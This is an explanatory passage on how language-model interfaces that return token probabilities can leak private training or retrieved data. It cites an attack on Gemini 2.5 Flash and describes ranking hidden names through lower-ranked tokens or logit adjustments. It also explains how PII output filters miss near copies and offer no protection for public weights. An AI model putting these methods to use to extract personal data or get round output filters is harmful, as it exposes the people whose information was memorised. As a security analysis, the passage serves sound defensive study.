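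Current interfaces often return some token probabilities along with the text, as Google's did when Furukawa and Oprea attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Exploiting the Shadows* (Zhou, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) describes such access as common and gives OpenAI's interface as an example. Developers use the probabilities to judge how confident a model is, so providers have a reason to keep offering them.

Zhou and colleagues found that private content, whether from training data or from documents retrieved to answer a question, can be absent from the model's reply but still be reachable through lower-ranked tokens. A provider that inspects only the finished reply will underestimate how much the interface leaks. Returning only the top token may not prevent this leakage, because some interfaces let users adjust the scores of individual tokens, which can reveal the ranking indirectly.

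Output filters check the text for PII before the user sees it, using fixed rules or a second model. If the interface also returns probabilities and the filter doesn't cover them, a search can still rank names that never appear in a reply. A filter that blocks only exact matches lets through near copies, such as "T. Vane" for "Tom Vane", but blocking every name would make the model useless for drafting a letter.

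As Furukawa and Oprea note, filters restrict what a model releases without removing what it has memorised. A provider can add a filter to a finished model without retraining it, but filters offer no protection once the weights are public, since anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave the filter out.
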